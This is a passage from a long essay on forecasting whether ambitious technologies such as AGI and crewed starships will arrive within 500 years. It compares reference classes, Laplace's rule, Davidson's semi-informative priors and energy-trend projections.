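Muehlhauser summarised his reading on older predictions in a post called *Futurism's Track Record*. His impression was that educated opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. He thought futurists judged feasibility far better, as long as their predictions did not grossly violate known physics, but often expected technologies too soon. They were also poor at predicting social consequences and which working inventions would sell.

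Muehlhauser based this on finding many old predictions and reading histories of invention. He called it an impression and said that a systematic survey would be expensive. For technologies that nobody had yet shown to be feasible or infeasible, he looked at whether informed opinion was moving towards the futurists' view. His example was human-level AI. In 1955 few intellectuals outside a small circle thought it was feasible, but many more did by 1980. This is a reasonable stopgap, but informed opinion can move towards a mistaken view, so it is weaker evidence than a working machine.

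Some of the gap that Muehlhauser noticed would appear even if futurists had no special insight, because no amount of waiting can refute a claim that a technology is feasible. Predictions of perpetual motion also don't count as failures under the proviso about known physics.

Airships fit his impression well. One commenter on the post recalled that people proposed them in the late 17th century, flew a prototype in the mid-19th and produced them in numbers just before the First World War. Writers had long expected airships to capture cities and sink navies, but they were bad at both. The same commenter thought that most technology predictions were wrong, whoever made them.

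### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has a clearer record of long-standing goals. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. It usually has a known date and exact wording, and a proof or counterexample settles it.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts measured the time taken to resolve conjectures. In 2014, its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and, if it had been resolved, when. They updated the list in 2020.

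They used a Kaplan–Meier estimator because averaging the waiting times of the solved conjectures would leave out the ones still open, which tend to have waited longest. The estimator goes through the conjectures by age. If 50 conjectures were still open at 30 years and mathematicians solved one at that age, the estimated share still open is multiplied by 49/50. A conjecture that is 70 years old and unsolved counts as open for those 70 years and then drops out of the calculation.

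The resulting curve closely matched a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures still open at any time would be resolved in the next 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has a 0.59 percent chance of being resolved within a year, about a 45 percent chance within a century, and a 95 percent chance within 500 years. Even for remembered conjectures, a 99 percent chance would take about 780 years.

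The figure has biases in both directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes the wait look shorter, or if it was among the hardest, which makes the wait look longer. The figure also counts counterexamples as resolutions, but a proof that a technology can't work does not produce the technology. If a quarter of resolutions were counterexamples, mathematicians would prove only about 71 percent of conjectures within 500 years.

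The date when a mathematical problem was solved can also be unclear. On a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Some of them had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody had found or checked the old solution.

### Six months in 2026

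The rate changed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. One of the papers narrowed the region where the hypothesis could fail. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in a whole strip beside that line, however thin, and the new proof ruled them out in a quarter of the region. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens called it a result "that I thought was complete science fiction". Six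 weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. The answer was 32 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Few of the AI results were cheap refutations. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

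With a half-life of 117 years, a list of 100 open problems should produce about 0.3 resolutions in six months. Resolving 32 in that time corresponds to a half-life of about 11 months. The comparison is rough because the two lists of problems differ, but no plausible difference between them explains a hundredfold change.

The old rate described mathematics fairly well when people did nearly all the work. A forecaster who relied on it would have done well every year until 2026, and nothing in that record would have warned them of the change. A base rate reflects the research methods of its period, so using it for the next 500 years assumes that those methods won't improve or decline much.

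That assumption can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose a goal has a 0.1 percent chance of success each year with present methods and a 5 percent chance with much better ones. If the better methods never arrive, the chance of success within 500 years is 39 percent. It rises to about 82 percent if they have a 0.25 percent chance of arriving each year, and to about 94 percent if they have a 0.5 percent chance. The record of the slow period can supply only the yearly chance of success with present methods.

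The new rate is no safer to extrapolate than the old one. The 68 problems still open on djbinder's list are probably harder on average than the 32 that have been solved, so the pace may drop. Mathematics also needs unusually little besides thought. A proof requires no factory, launch site or treaty, and a computer can check it. Better research methods might produce a starship design much sooner, but the ship would still need funding, and a 250-year voyage to Proxima would be no shorter. The machine that can do any intellectual work is much closer to mathematics in this respect, and AI systems that prove famous conjectures already do part of that work.

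### Which record applies?

The starship has several possible base rates, because any event belongs to many classes and those classes have different rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Each of the classes below could be described as "ambitious technical goals that people had long hoped to reach".

| Reference class | Record | Chance within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion machines | None ever built | 0% |
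| Bacon's car, ship and flying machine | None within 500 years, all within about 650 | 0% |
| Boyle's wishes, strictly graded | 8 of 24 in 360 years | 43% |
| Conjectures up to 2020 | Half resolved every 117 years | 95% |
| Boyle's wishes, generously graded | 23 of 24 in 360 years | 99% |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | About 45 of 100 in 33 years | over 99.9% |
| Most-discussed problems in 2026 | 32 of 100 in six months | over 99.9% |

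Some of these cases are easy to criticise. Physics forbids perpetual motion but not starflight. Bacon's three vehicles all depended on the invention of engines, so they are closer to one case than to three. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations that already looked likely within a generation. But someone who wants a high or low number can find fault with the entries at the other end of the table.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works for life insurance, where a company can look up thousands of 60-year-old smokers. For the starship, the narrowest class is crewed voyages to other stars, and there have been none. Widening the class to crewed space flights, then to new kinds of vehicle, then to all technical goals adds cases that are less and less like the starship.

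Even within one subject, the success rate varies with the size of the list. The October release covered about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted. According to Leech and colleagues, it included proofs for 90 of the 500 problems (18 percent) on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). In djbinder's top 100, which also counts other solvers and later results, the figure is 32 percent. A forecaster asked about one particular famous problem could have defended any of these three figures as the base rate. ProofAtlas keeps solved problems on record with their original ranks, so nobody can change that reference class unnoticed once the results are in.

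Forecasters can reduce bias by choosing their reference classes before they look up the rates, and by asking what held back the cases in each class. Cases held back by a missing idea, such as conjectures, are a better guide to thinking machines, while those held back by the lack of money and an engine are more useful for starships.

When several classes remain plausible, a forecaster can take a weighted average of the probabilities they imply. This makes near-certainty hard to reach. If the strict reading of Boyle's list gets a weight of only 10 percent, the average can't exceed about 94 percent, even if every other class implies certainty. To reach 99 percent, the forecaster would have to give that reading a weight of less than 2 percent.

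## Turning years without success into a probability

When forecasters can't agree on a reference class, they can still use the goal's own record of failure. In the seventy years since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field, researchers have tried without success to build a machine that can do all the intellectual work a person can. Dividing successes by years of trying gives a zero chance of success next year, but the same calculation would have given zero for aeroplanes in 1902, the year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Forecasters need a method that counts past failures as evidence without treating future success as impossible.

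### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate a probability from past results by asking how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For a technology, a trial can be a year of work.

Call the chance of success in any one year p. Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of failing n years running is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, that is

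P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of failing n + m years running is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the next m years all fail when n have failed already. The chance of a success within those m years is the remainder:

P(success within m years) = m/(n + m + 1)

For AI, n is 70. With m set to 500, the result is 500/571, or 88 percent.

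After 70 failures, the rule gives the next year a 1 in 72 chance of success. A forecaster who treated that rate as known and put it into the constant-hazard formula would get 99.9 percent over 500 years. Laplace's rule gives 88 percent because it treats the rate as uncertain, so each further failure is a reason to think that p is small. If another century passed without success, the chance for the year after would drop to 1 in 172.

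### Slicing time more finely

When a period has no natural division into trials, the forecast from Laplace's rule depends on how we divide it. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists using the rule to forecast the next ten years in a region that has just gone ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the past decade as one trial and gets a 33 percent chance of an earthquake, while Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 48 percent.

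They disagree because Ada began with even odds of an earthquake in the first decade, while Byron began with even odds in the first year. Byron's assumption implies a 91 percent chance over that decade.

Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to cut time into smaller and smaller slices and see where the answer settles. It settles at

P(success within m years) = m/(n + m)

This time-invariant version gives the same answer whether time is measured in days, years or decades. For AI it still gives 88 percent, since one year more or less hardly matters after 70. Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that favours no particular unit of time, but it implied that an event with no successes on record would never happen. To get a usable answer, they added one imaginary success to the record, which is an optimistic assumption.

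The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in 1993 by assuming that an observer encounters something at a random moment in its lifetime. A search that has lasted n years will end within m more only if at least n/(n + m) of it is already over. A random moment falls that late with probability m/(n + m). A search that has failed for 70 years therefore has even odds of lasting another 70. The longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on, a pattern often called the Lindy effect.

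Gott's rule assumes that we are asking at a random moment in the search, which is doubtful for AI. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that many more of the people who ask when AI will arrive live near the end of the search than near its start. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of the end, so a typical questioner is closer to success than the rule implies.

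Gott's rule can also underestimate how long something will last. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for one more month. Most buildings last far longer than that, and anyone who knows this should ignore the rule here.

For a 500-year claim, the rule m/(n + m) gives 99 percent or more only if people have been trying for about five years or less, because m must be at least 99 times as large as n. After 70 years of failure it gives 88 percent, and after 500 years it gives 50 percent. The rule therefore gives the highest probabilities to projects that have barely begun. For example, an alchemist five years into the search for the philosopher's stone could have used it to claim a 99 percent chance of success within 500 years.

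Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their version when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. They also say it gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record is too short to outweigh them. The first warning clearly applies to a 500-year forecast based on five years of evidence, and 70 years may also be too short.

### Davidson's repair

If every value of p is equally likely, the average is one half. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this assumption, the people at Dartmouth should have expected even odds of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. With months as the trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99 percent. People familiar with ambitious research would not start with odds that high, and some of the initial optimism remains in the estimate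 even after 70 failures.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but changed the starting point. He asked what someone should believe about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He called this forecast a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge about research but none about how AI works.

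His method needs four inputs. One is the first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first year of serious effort, which he writes as 1/N. Another is the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how fast the forecast falls as failures mount up. The remaining two are the date when the count begins and the definition of a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

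1/(N + n/v)

With one virtual success, the chance over a longer period works out as

P(success within m trials) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N is 300. After 70 failures, that gives a probability of 500/869, or 58 percent.

The starting point is in effect an imaginary record added to the real one. Laplace adds one success and one failure, while Davidson adds one success and 299 failures. Those 299 imaginary years count for much more than the 70 real ones, so Davidson's answer depends mainly on how hard he assumed the problem was before counting the real years. With these inputs, the chance of success would take more than 36,000 years to reach 99 percent.

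### Where the inputs come from

Davidson took the first-trial probability from four reference classes, and called all four arguments fairly weak. The class he trusted most was ambitious but feasible technology that an established scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because people remember successful fields better than failed ones, he made a conservative estimate that assumes only a 25 percent chance of success in the first century, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate assumes a 50 percent chance within 50 years, which gives 1/50.

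He used two other classes to set upper limits. If researchers in 2020 were working on ten technologies that would transform society, applying the method to all ten shouldn't predict many arrivals within a decade. He took this to mean at most about 1/100. Past developments that transformed work and society were rare, which suggested at most 1/130. He trusted the class of mathematical conjectures least, although it had the best data. AI Impacts' record of conjectures implied about 1/170.

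Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With calendar-year trials, this range gives a probability between 1.5 and 9 percent for the 16 years to 2036, the period he mostly wrote about. After 70 failures, the same range gives between 32 and 75 percent over 500 years. Even his optimistic 1/50 gives only 81 percent.

He chose the number of virtual successes by asking how far repeated failure should lower a reasonable person's estimate. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/100, and then 100 years pass without success. With a tenth of a virtual success, the yearly chance drops to 1/1,100, which he thought far too large a change. With ten, it drops only to 1/110, a very small change after a century of failure. With one, it drops to 1/200. He preferred values between a half and one, and found that the choice between them made little difference to his forecast for 2036.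 The difference grows with the horizon. Over 500 years, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the probability from 58 percent to about 45 percent.

The start date should mark the point after which failure counts as evidence. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Starting in 2000 raises the 500-year probability only from 58 to 61 percent. A sceptic could argue instead that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as a failure, the probability falls to about 6 percent.

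But a year in the Bronze Age should count for far less as an attempt at AI than a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by its population, economic growth or technical progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With that many trials, the chance of success over 500 years is 46 to 50 percent.

### Counting effort instead of years

The same weighting problem applies to recent years, because many more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. A field with 1,000 researcher-years needs ten more to complete a trial, while one with 100,000 needs 1,000 more.

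He used percentages because economists have found that the number of researchers in many fields grows exponentially while progress stays roughly steady. In the model he borrowed, each 1 percent increase in total research improves the technology by a fixed percentage. If each of these improvements is equally likely to produce AGI, then each 1 percent increase in research is also equally likely to produce it.

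The effect on the hazard rate depends on how fast the field grows. If the number of researchers rises by a fixed percentage each year, the total research done so far grows at the same rate, and each year contains the same number of trials. Davidson took the growth of research in the United States, about 4.3 percent a year, as typical. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year, so he counted about two and a half times as many trials in a year of AI research as in a typical year. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

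The number of researchers can't keep growing at 11 percent a year for 500 years, at least if they are people, because it would multiply by about 34,000 in a single century. Once the number levels off, each new year adds a smaller percentage to the total years of effort, and the hazard falls. In the long run, a new trial takes place only when that total has grown by 1 percent, which takes five years in a field that is 500 years old.

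So the last centuries of a long horizon may add very little to the probability of success. With a first-trial probability equivalent to 1/300 a year, AI would have a 72 percent chance of success if research effort grew by 11 percent a year for the whole 500 years, but about 37 percent if that growth stopped in 2100. If effort is what matters, the earlier figure of 58 percent likewise requires research to keep growing by 4.3 percent a year, which would multiply it more than a billionfold by 2526. If that growth stopped in 2100, the figure would fall to 28 percent. AI systems that do research themselves could postpone the levelling off, but the forecaster would then have to predict how much research they will do.

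Davidson's third definition of a trial was a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. To set the chance of success per trial, he had to compare the effect of more computation with that of more research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time. He inferred that doubling the research had about the same effect as doubling computation five times.

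He also tried a biological comparison, which assumed a 50 percent chance of success by the time a developer used as much computation as a human brain performs by age 30, which he put at about 10^24 operations. After combining several such methods, he arrived at 15 percent for 2036, because computation was growing so quickly that many trials would fit into 16 years.

### The result for 2100, and AI since 2020

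Davidson gave about equal weight to calendar years, researcher-years and computation in his central forecast, and set aside 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2100 were 5 and 35 percent.

Davidson counted the years without AGI through the end of 2020. Counting each calendar year as one trial, the six further years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Davidson also calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his combined forecast of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent.

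The method records only whether anyone has built AGI, so it counts 2026 as a failure in the same way as 1962, even though AI helped to solve many long-open problems in 2026. In November of that year, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress and said that, for some people, it is the most important evidence available. In 2020 he thought this evidence should lower near-term forecasts, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It is now a strong reason to go well above his figures for the next few decades.

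Spending on computation has also exceeded Davidson's more cautious assumption that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and in 2023 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Google's PaLM passed 10^24 operations in 2022 without becoming AGI. In Davidson's terms, developers have gone through the trials faster than his cautious assumption implied, and those trials have failed.

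### What if it can't be done?

All these rules assume that success will come eventually. People have been designing perpetual motion machines for roughly 800 years, and Gott's rule would put the chance of a working one within the next 500 years at 38 percent. To avoid this, a forecaster can start with some probability that the goal is impossible and raise it as the years of failure accumulate.

Suppose the probability that the machine is impossible, before considering the record, is 10 percent. If it's impossible, 70 straight failures are certain. If it's possible, the chance of 70 straight failures under Laplace's rule is 1/71. The weights are therefore 10 percent for impossible and about 1.3 percent (0.9 × 1/71) for possible. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives an 89 percent probability that the machine is impossible. Multiplying the remaining 11 percent by Laplace's 88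 percent gives a chance of about 10 percent that the machine arrives within 500 years.

With Davidson's 1/300, the chance of 70 failures was 299/369, or 81 percent, if the machine is possible. By the same calculation as before, those failures raise the probability that it is impossible only from 10 to 12 percent. Allowing for that possibility lowers the chance of success within 500 years from 58 to 51 percent.

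| First-trial probability | Chance of 70 failures if possible | Success within 500 years if possible | Chance that it is impossible, after 70 failures | Success within 500 years overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 88% | 89% | 10% |
| 1/50 | 41% | 81% | 21% | 64% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 75% | 16% | 63% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 81% | 58% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 32% | 11% | 28% |

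The two forecasts change by such different amounts because the failures were surprising under only one of them. Someone who expected quick success and then saw 70 years of failure has good reason to suspect that the thing can't be done. Those 70 years of failure are 71 times as likely if success is impossible as they are under Laplace's starting point, but only about 1.2 times as likely as they are under Davidson's. Even a 1 percent initial chance of impossibility would therefore cut Laplace's forecast from 88 percent to 51 percent, but Davidson's only from 58 percent to 57 percent.

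An optimist therefore can't reach near-certainty by claiming that the problem is easy. With a 10 percent initial chance of impossibility, one virtual success and 70 failures, the overall chance is at most about 64 percent, whatever the first-trial probability. Raising the first-trial probability past the value that gives this maximum lowers the overall chance, because the failures become stronger evidence that the machine is impossible.

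The optimist can instead argue for a lower chance of impossibility. That's reasonable for a thinking machine, since the brain already does the work and AI systems now do much of it. Davidson put the chance of impossibility at 10 percent in his central forecast and 20 percent in his low one, but he wrote before most of that progress. A forecast for turning lead into gold cheaply would start with a much higher figure and count failures from a much earlier date.

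### When did anyone start on a starship?

This is all hard to apply to the starship because there are hardly any failures to count. Davidson counts a year as a trial only if it included sustained research on the problem. Counting every year since 1968, when Dyson published his designs, would give 58 failures and, by Laplace's rule, an 89 percent chance of success within 500 years, but nobody spent those years trying to build his ships.

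If serious work hasn't begun, n is zero, and Laplace's rule gives a 99.8 percent chance of success within 500 years. The rule would give the starship a much higher probability than the thinking machine only because nobody has tried to build a starship.

Davidson's version is less absurd, but it needs a future start date. A crew taking 250 years to reach Proxima would have to leave by about 2275 to meet the deadline. If we assume his 1/300 for the sake of argument, and serious work started now and never stopped, engineers would have a 45 percent chance of having a ship ready by then. If work started in 2126, the chance would be 33 percent. If it started after 2275, they couldn't meet the deadline at that speed. The probability therefore depends on when somebody decides to fund the work, and we can't infer that date from a count of past failures.

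Davidson suggests using his method differently for projects that would give plenty of warning. A large settlement on Mars can't appear next year, because people would already have seen the preparations. He would therefore forecast when clear signs of a settlement will appear, and leave forecasting the settlement itself for later. For a starship, such a sign might be the first full-size engine.

### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

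Critics of the method object to its most important input, the probability of success on the first trial. AGI needed many advances that build on one another, so the true chance of producing it in 1957 was practically zero, and it's hard to say what a first-trial probability of 1/300 refers to. The yearly chance should also have risen as the field learned more, but the formula makes it highest at the start.

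Davidson accepts that the assumption of identical, independent trials is false. One of his responses is to start the count later, once success was at least conceivable. He also built versions in which researchers must complete several separate tasks, so the chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He kept the total chance of AGI in the first century at 25 percent, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in later ones. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two tasks and to 6.9 percent with a hundred.

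These versions don't assume that anyone knows how many tasks remain. If several are known to be unfinished, and progress on one is no evidence of progress on the others, the near-term probability of finishing them all is much lower. By Laplace's rule, three tasks that are each unfinished after 64 years of work have only a 0.8 percent chance of all being finished within 16 more, compared with 20 percent for a single task. The reduction is proportionally smaller over a long horizon. After 70 years without success, three such tasks have a 67 percent chance of all being finished within 500 more years, compared with 88 percent for one.

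His more basic defence is that the formula does not need the trials. It gives a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might need, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years of work. Someone who finds "the chance in 1957" meaningless can still say whether 299 years seems too long or too short.

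That answers the objection about meaning, but it doesn't settle what shape the spread should have. Davidson argued that any other reasonable shape would change his 2036 forecast of 4 percent by less than a factor of two, which is a tolerable error for a number that small. He made no such claim for 500 years, where a factor of two either way from 58 percent would give a range from 29 percent to 100 percent.

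## Projecting trends across centuries

Davidson's method leaves out how close anyone has come to success. Trend projection starts from exactly that. A forecaster measures something that has been growing, works out how much of it the technology needs, and calculates when the trend will get there. If the quantity now stands at Q, the technology needs T, and growth continues at a rate g per year, the wait is

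years = ln(T/Q) / ln(1 + g)

If a technology needs 1,000 times as much of a resource as people have now, growth of 2 percent a year would provide it in 349 years. At 3 percent it would take 234 years, and at 1 percent it would take 694, so an error of one percentage point in the growth rate can change whether the technology is predicted to arrive within 500 years.

To support an upper bound on when a technology will arrive, a forecaster needs a measurable quantity, a known threshold, and a reason to expect growth to continue until the quantity reaches it. Reaching the threshold must also be enough to produce the technology. A starship needs a certain amount of energy to leave, but having that energy doesn't mean anyone can build the ship, so an energy trend can only give the earliest plausible date.

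### How long projections have fared

Economists can test long-range forecasts against unusually long records. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 series on measures such as growth, inflation and interest rates, each covering about 150 years in one country. They fitted six statistical models to the first 48 years of each series. From each model they calculated a range that should have a 68 percent chance of containing the series' average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process.

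One of the better models assumes that a variable drifts back towards its usual level after a shock. For variables that behave roughly this way, such as growth in income per person, the model's predicted ranges typically contained 70 percent of the ten-year averages, 66 percent of the 25-year averages and 54 percent of the 50-year averages. At 50 years, the figure ranged from 28 to 80 percent across the middle half of individual series. Lunsford and West concluded that none of the six models was well calibrated that far ahead.

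Another model, which lets a variable drift without returning to its usual level, gave ranges that contained nearly all the 50-year averages for the same variables. Those ranges were about 24 times as wide as the simplest model's, which made them more likely to contain the averages but less informative.

Even 150 years of data allow only two 50-year forecasts that don't overlap, so this evidence is limited. Lunsford and West tested 68 percent ranges because outcomes outside a 90 or 95 percent range are too rare to study in records of this length. Testing a 99 percent claim would require a far longer record, even for a 50-year horizon.

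Climate modellers have done better. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed, over periods of up to 40 years. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three too cool.

A climate projection combines physics with a guess about how much greenhouse gas people will emit. The physics gives the warming that follows from a given forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. To test the physics alone, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing in the models with the observed value, and found that 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with it.

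The best-known case is a 1988 projection of global warming by climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues. Their middle scenario, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54 percent. Much of the error arose because climate forcing in the scenario rose 27 percent faster than actual forcing, mainly because they expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases that include refrigerants. When the forcing is corrected, the projection agrees with observations.

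Some of the early climate models' successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made their projected warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow, so the two mistakes roughly cancelled. Still, the relationship between forcing and temperature held up for decades, while the guesses about human behaviour often didn't, and a starship forecast depends heavily on such guesses.

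### Growth that can't last

Over 500 years, growth of 1 percent a year multiplies a quantity by about 145, growth of 2 percent by about 20,000, and growth of 3 percent by about 2.6 million. An error of one percentage point in the average rate therefore changes the projected result by a factor of more than 100.

Even a long, steady trend can produce implausible results when projected across centuries. According to Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), energy use in the United States grew by a steady 2.9 percent a year from 1650. Another 500 years of that growth would multiply American energy use by about 1.6 million.

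In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy calculates when growth in energy use would reach physical limits. He assumes growth of 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the recent world average and gives a convenient factor of ten per century. At that rate, in just over 400 years people would use more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun, and about 900 years after that they would use more than the Sun's entire output.

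Heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it gets hotter. Balancing the heat coming in against the heat going out gives the surface temperature in kelvin:

T = [(S + H) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

S is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun. H is the heat from human energy use, about 0.11 watts per square metre of the same disc in 2000. The constant σ (sigma) is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the 33 degrees is a rough allowance for the natural greenhouse effect. These values give a T of 288 kelvin, or 15°C, which is about right.

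If H grows tenfold every century, waste heat alone warms the Earth by 0.7°C by 2200, 7°C by 2300 and 54°C by 2400. The surface reaches the boiling point of water shortly before 2430, nearly a century before the starship's deadline.

Murphy offers this to illustrate an absurdity, not as a prediction. Growth in energy use has slowed over the past 50 years, and he expects it to stop long before waste heat matters. But the limit applies to any energy source that releases extra heat on Earth, including those nobody has invented yet. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) added greenhouse warming to the calculation and allowed total warming of 7°C. It found that an economy growing by 2 percent a year would reach 7°C within a few centuries at best, even with fusion power. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) extends the point to other Earth-like planets,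 where ever-growing energy use would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years.

An economy might keep growing without using more energy. The world already needs about 1 percent less energy each year to produce the same value of goods and services. Much of that decline comes from better efficiency, which has limits. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum.

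Suppose physical production stops growing when it makes up half the economy, and everything else grows fast enough to expand the whole economy tenfold each century. Food, energy and materials would then fall to 5 percent of the economy after one century and 0.5 percent after two. Murphy finds this ludicrous, because one rich person could buy the entire supply of things everybody needs and then raise the price. This argument is weaker than the one about heat, because food in rich countries has already fallen from most of a typical household's budget to a small part of it, and no law of physics determines how small that share can get. But anyone who expects economic growth to make a starship cheap, as Dyson did, is relying on growth in physical production, which may stop.

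### The energy for a starship

Millis based his launch dates on energy because a better engine can't reduce the kinetic energy a ship needs. World energy production grew by an average of 1.89 percent a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. He also had to guess what share of its energy a society would give to a starship. He based that share on the Space Shuttle, whose launches in 1985, the peak year, used 1.3 millionths of the energy the United States consumed.

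His colony ship carries 500 people, weighs 25,000 tonnes and goes only just fast enough to escape the Sun's gravity. Its launch date of around 2200 assumes perfect propulsion. With a rocket whose exhaust moves at 3 percent of the speed of light, the date moves to 2482.

A crew bound for the nearest star, Proxima, has to go much faster. Proxima is 4.24 light-years away, so at 1 percent of the speed of light the flight takes 424 years, and the ship must leave by 2102 to arrive by 2526. At 5 percent, it could leave as late as about 2441. The table applies Millis's growth rate to his 25,000-tonne ship, assuming perfect propulsion and enough energy to stop at the destination. The last column shows the result of using the same energy growth in Murphy's equation.

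| Speed (share of light speed) | Flight time | Must leave by | Energy for the ship, as a share of world output that year | Warming from waste heat by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 424 years | 2102 | 7% | 0.05°C |
| 2% | 212 years | 2314 | 0.6% | 2.6°C |
| 5% | 85 years | 2441 | 0.3% | 24°C |
| 10% | 42 years | 2483 | 0.6% | 47°C |

The slow ship has to leave within about 75 years and would use 7 percent of a year's energy production. The two fast ships look feasible only because the projection includes an energy supply that would make the Earth uninhabitable unless people produced and used most of it in space. A ship traveling at about 2 percent of light speed is the most plausible of the four, but it would still need more than 4,000 times the share of energy that the Shuttle took. If it never got a larger share than the Shuttle did, it couldn't leave until about 2760, when people would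 be using about 125 times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

The choice of growth rate matters just as much. If energy production grows one standard deviation more slowly than average, the 2 percent ship would take 108 percent of the world's energy output for 2314. If it grows one standard deviation faster, the ship would take 0.003 percent. Millis got his average from 27 years of data, and the economic tests give little reason to trust such an average over the next 300.

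According to the projection, energy doesn't rule out an arrival by 2526, but people would have to decide to devote a share of the world's energy thousands of times larger than any space programme has yet received. No trend in energy production shows when they will make that decision.

Steady progress can even delay the voyage, because a later, faster ship may overtake any ship that leaves. Millis calls this problem "incessant obsolescence." In the table, a crew leaving in 2314 and a crew leaving in 2441 arrive in the same year, so the first crew would spend an extra 127 years in space without arriving any sooner. Each generation therefore has a reason to leave the voyage to the next. Millis notes that the problem eventually goes away, when waiting for a faster ship no longer means arriving sooner. It also doesn't matter to people who want to get away from Earth rather than reach a star first.

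### How far has AI come?

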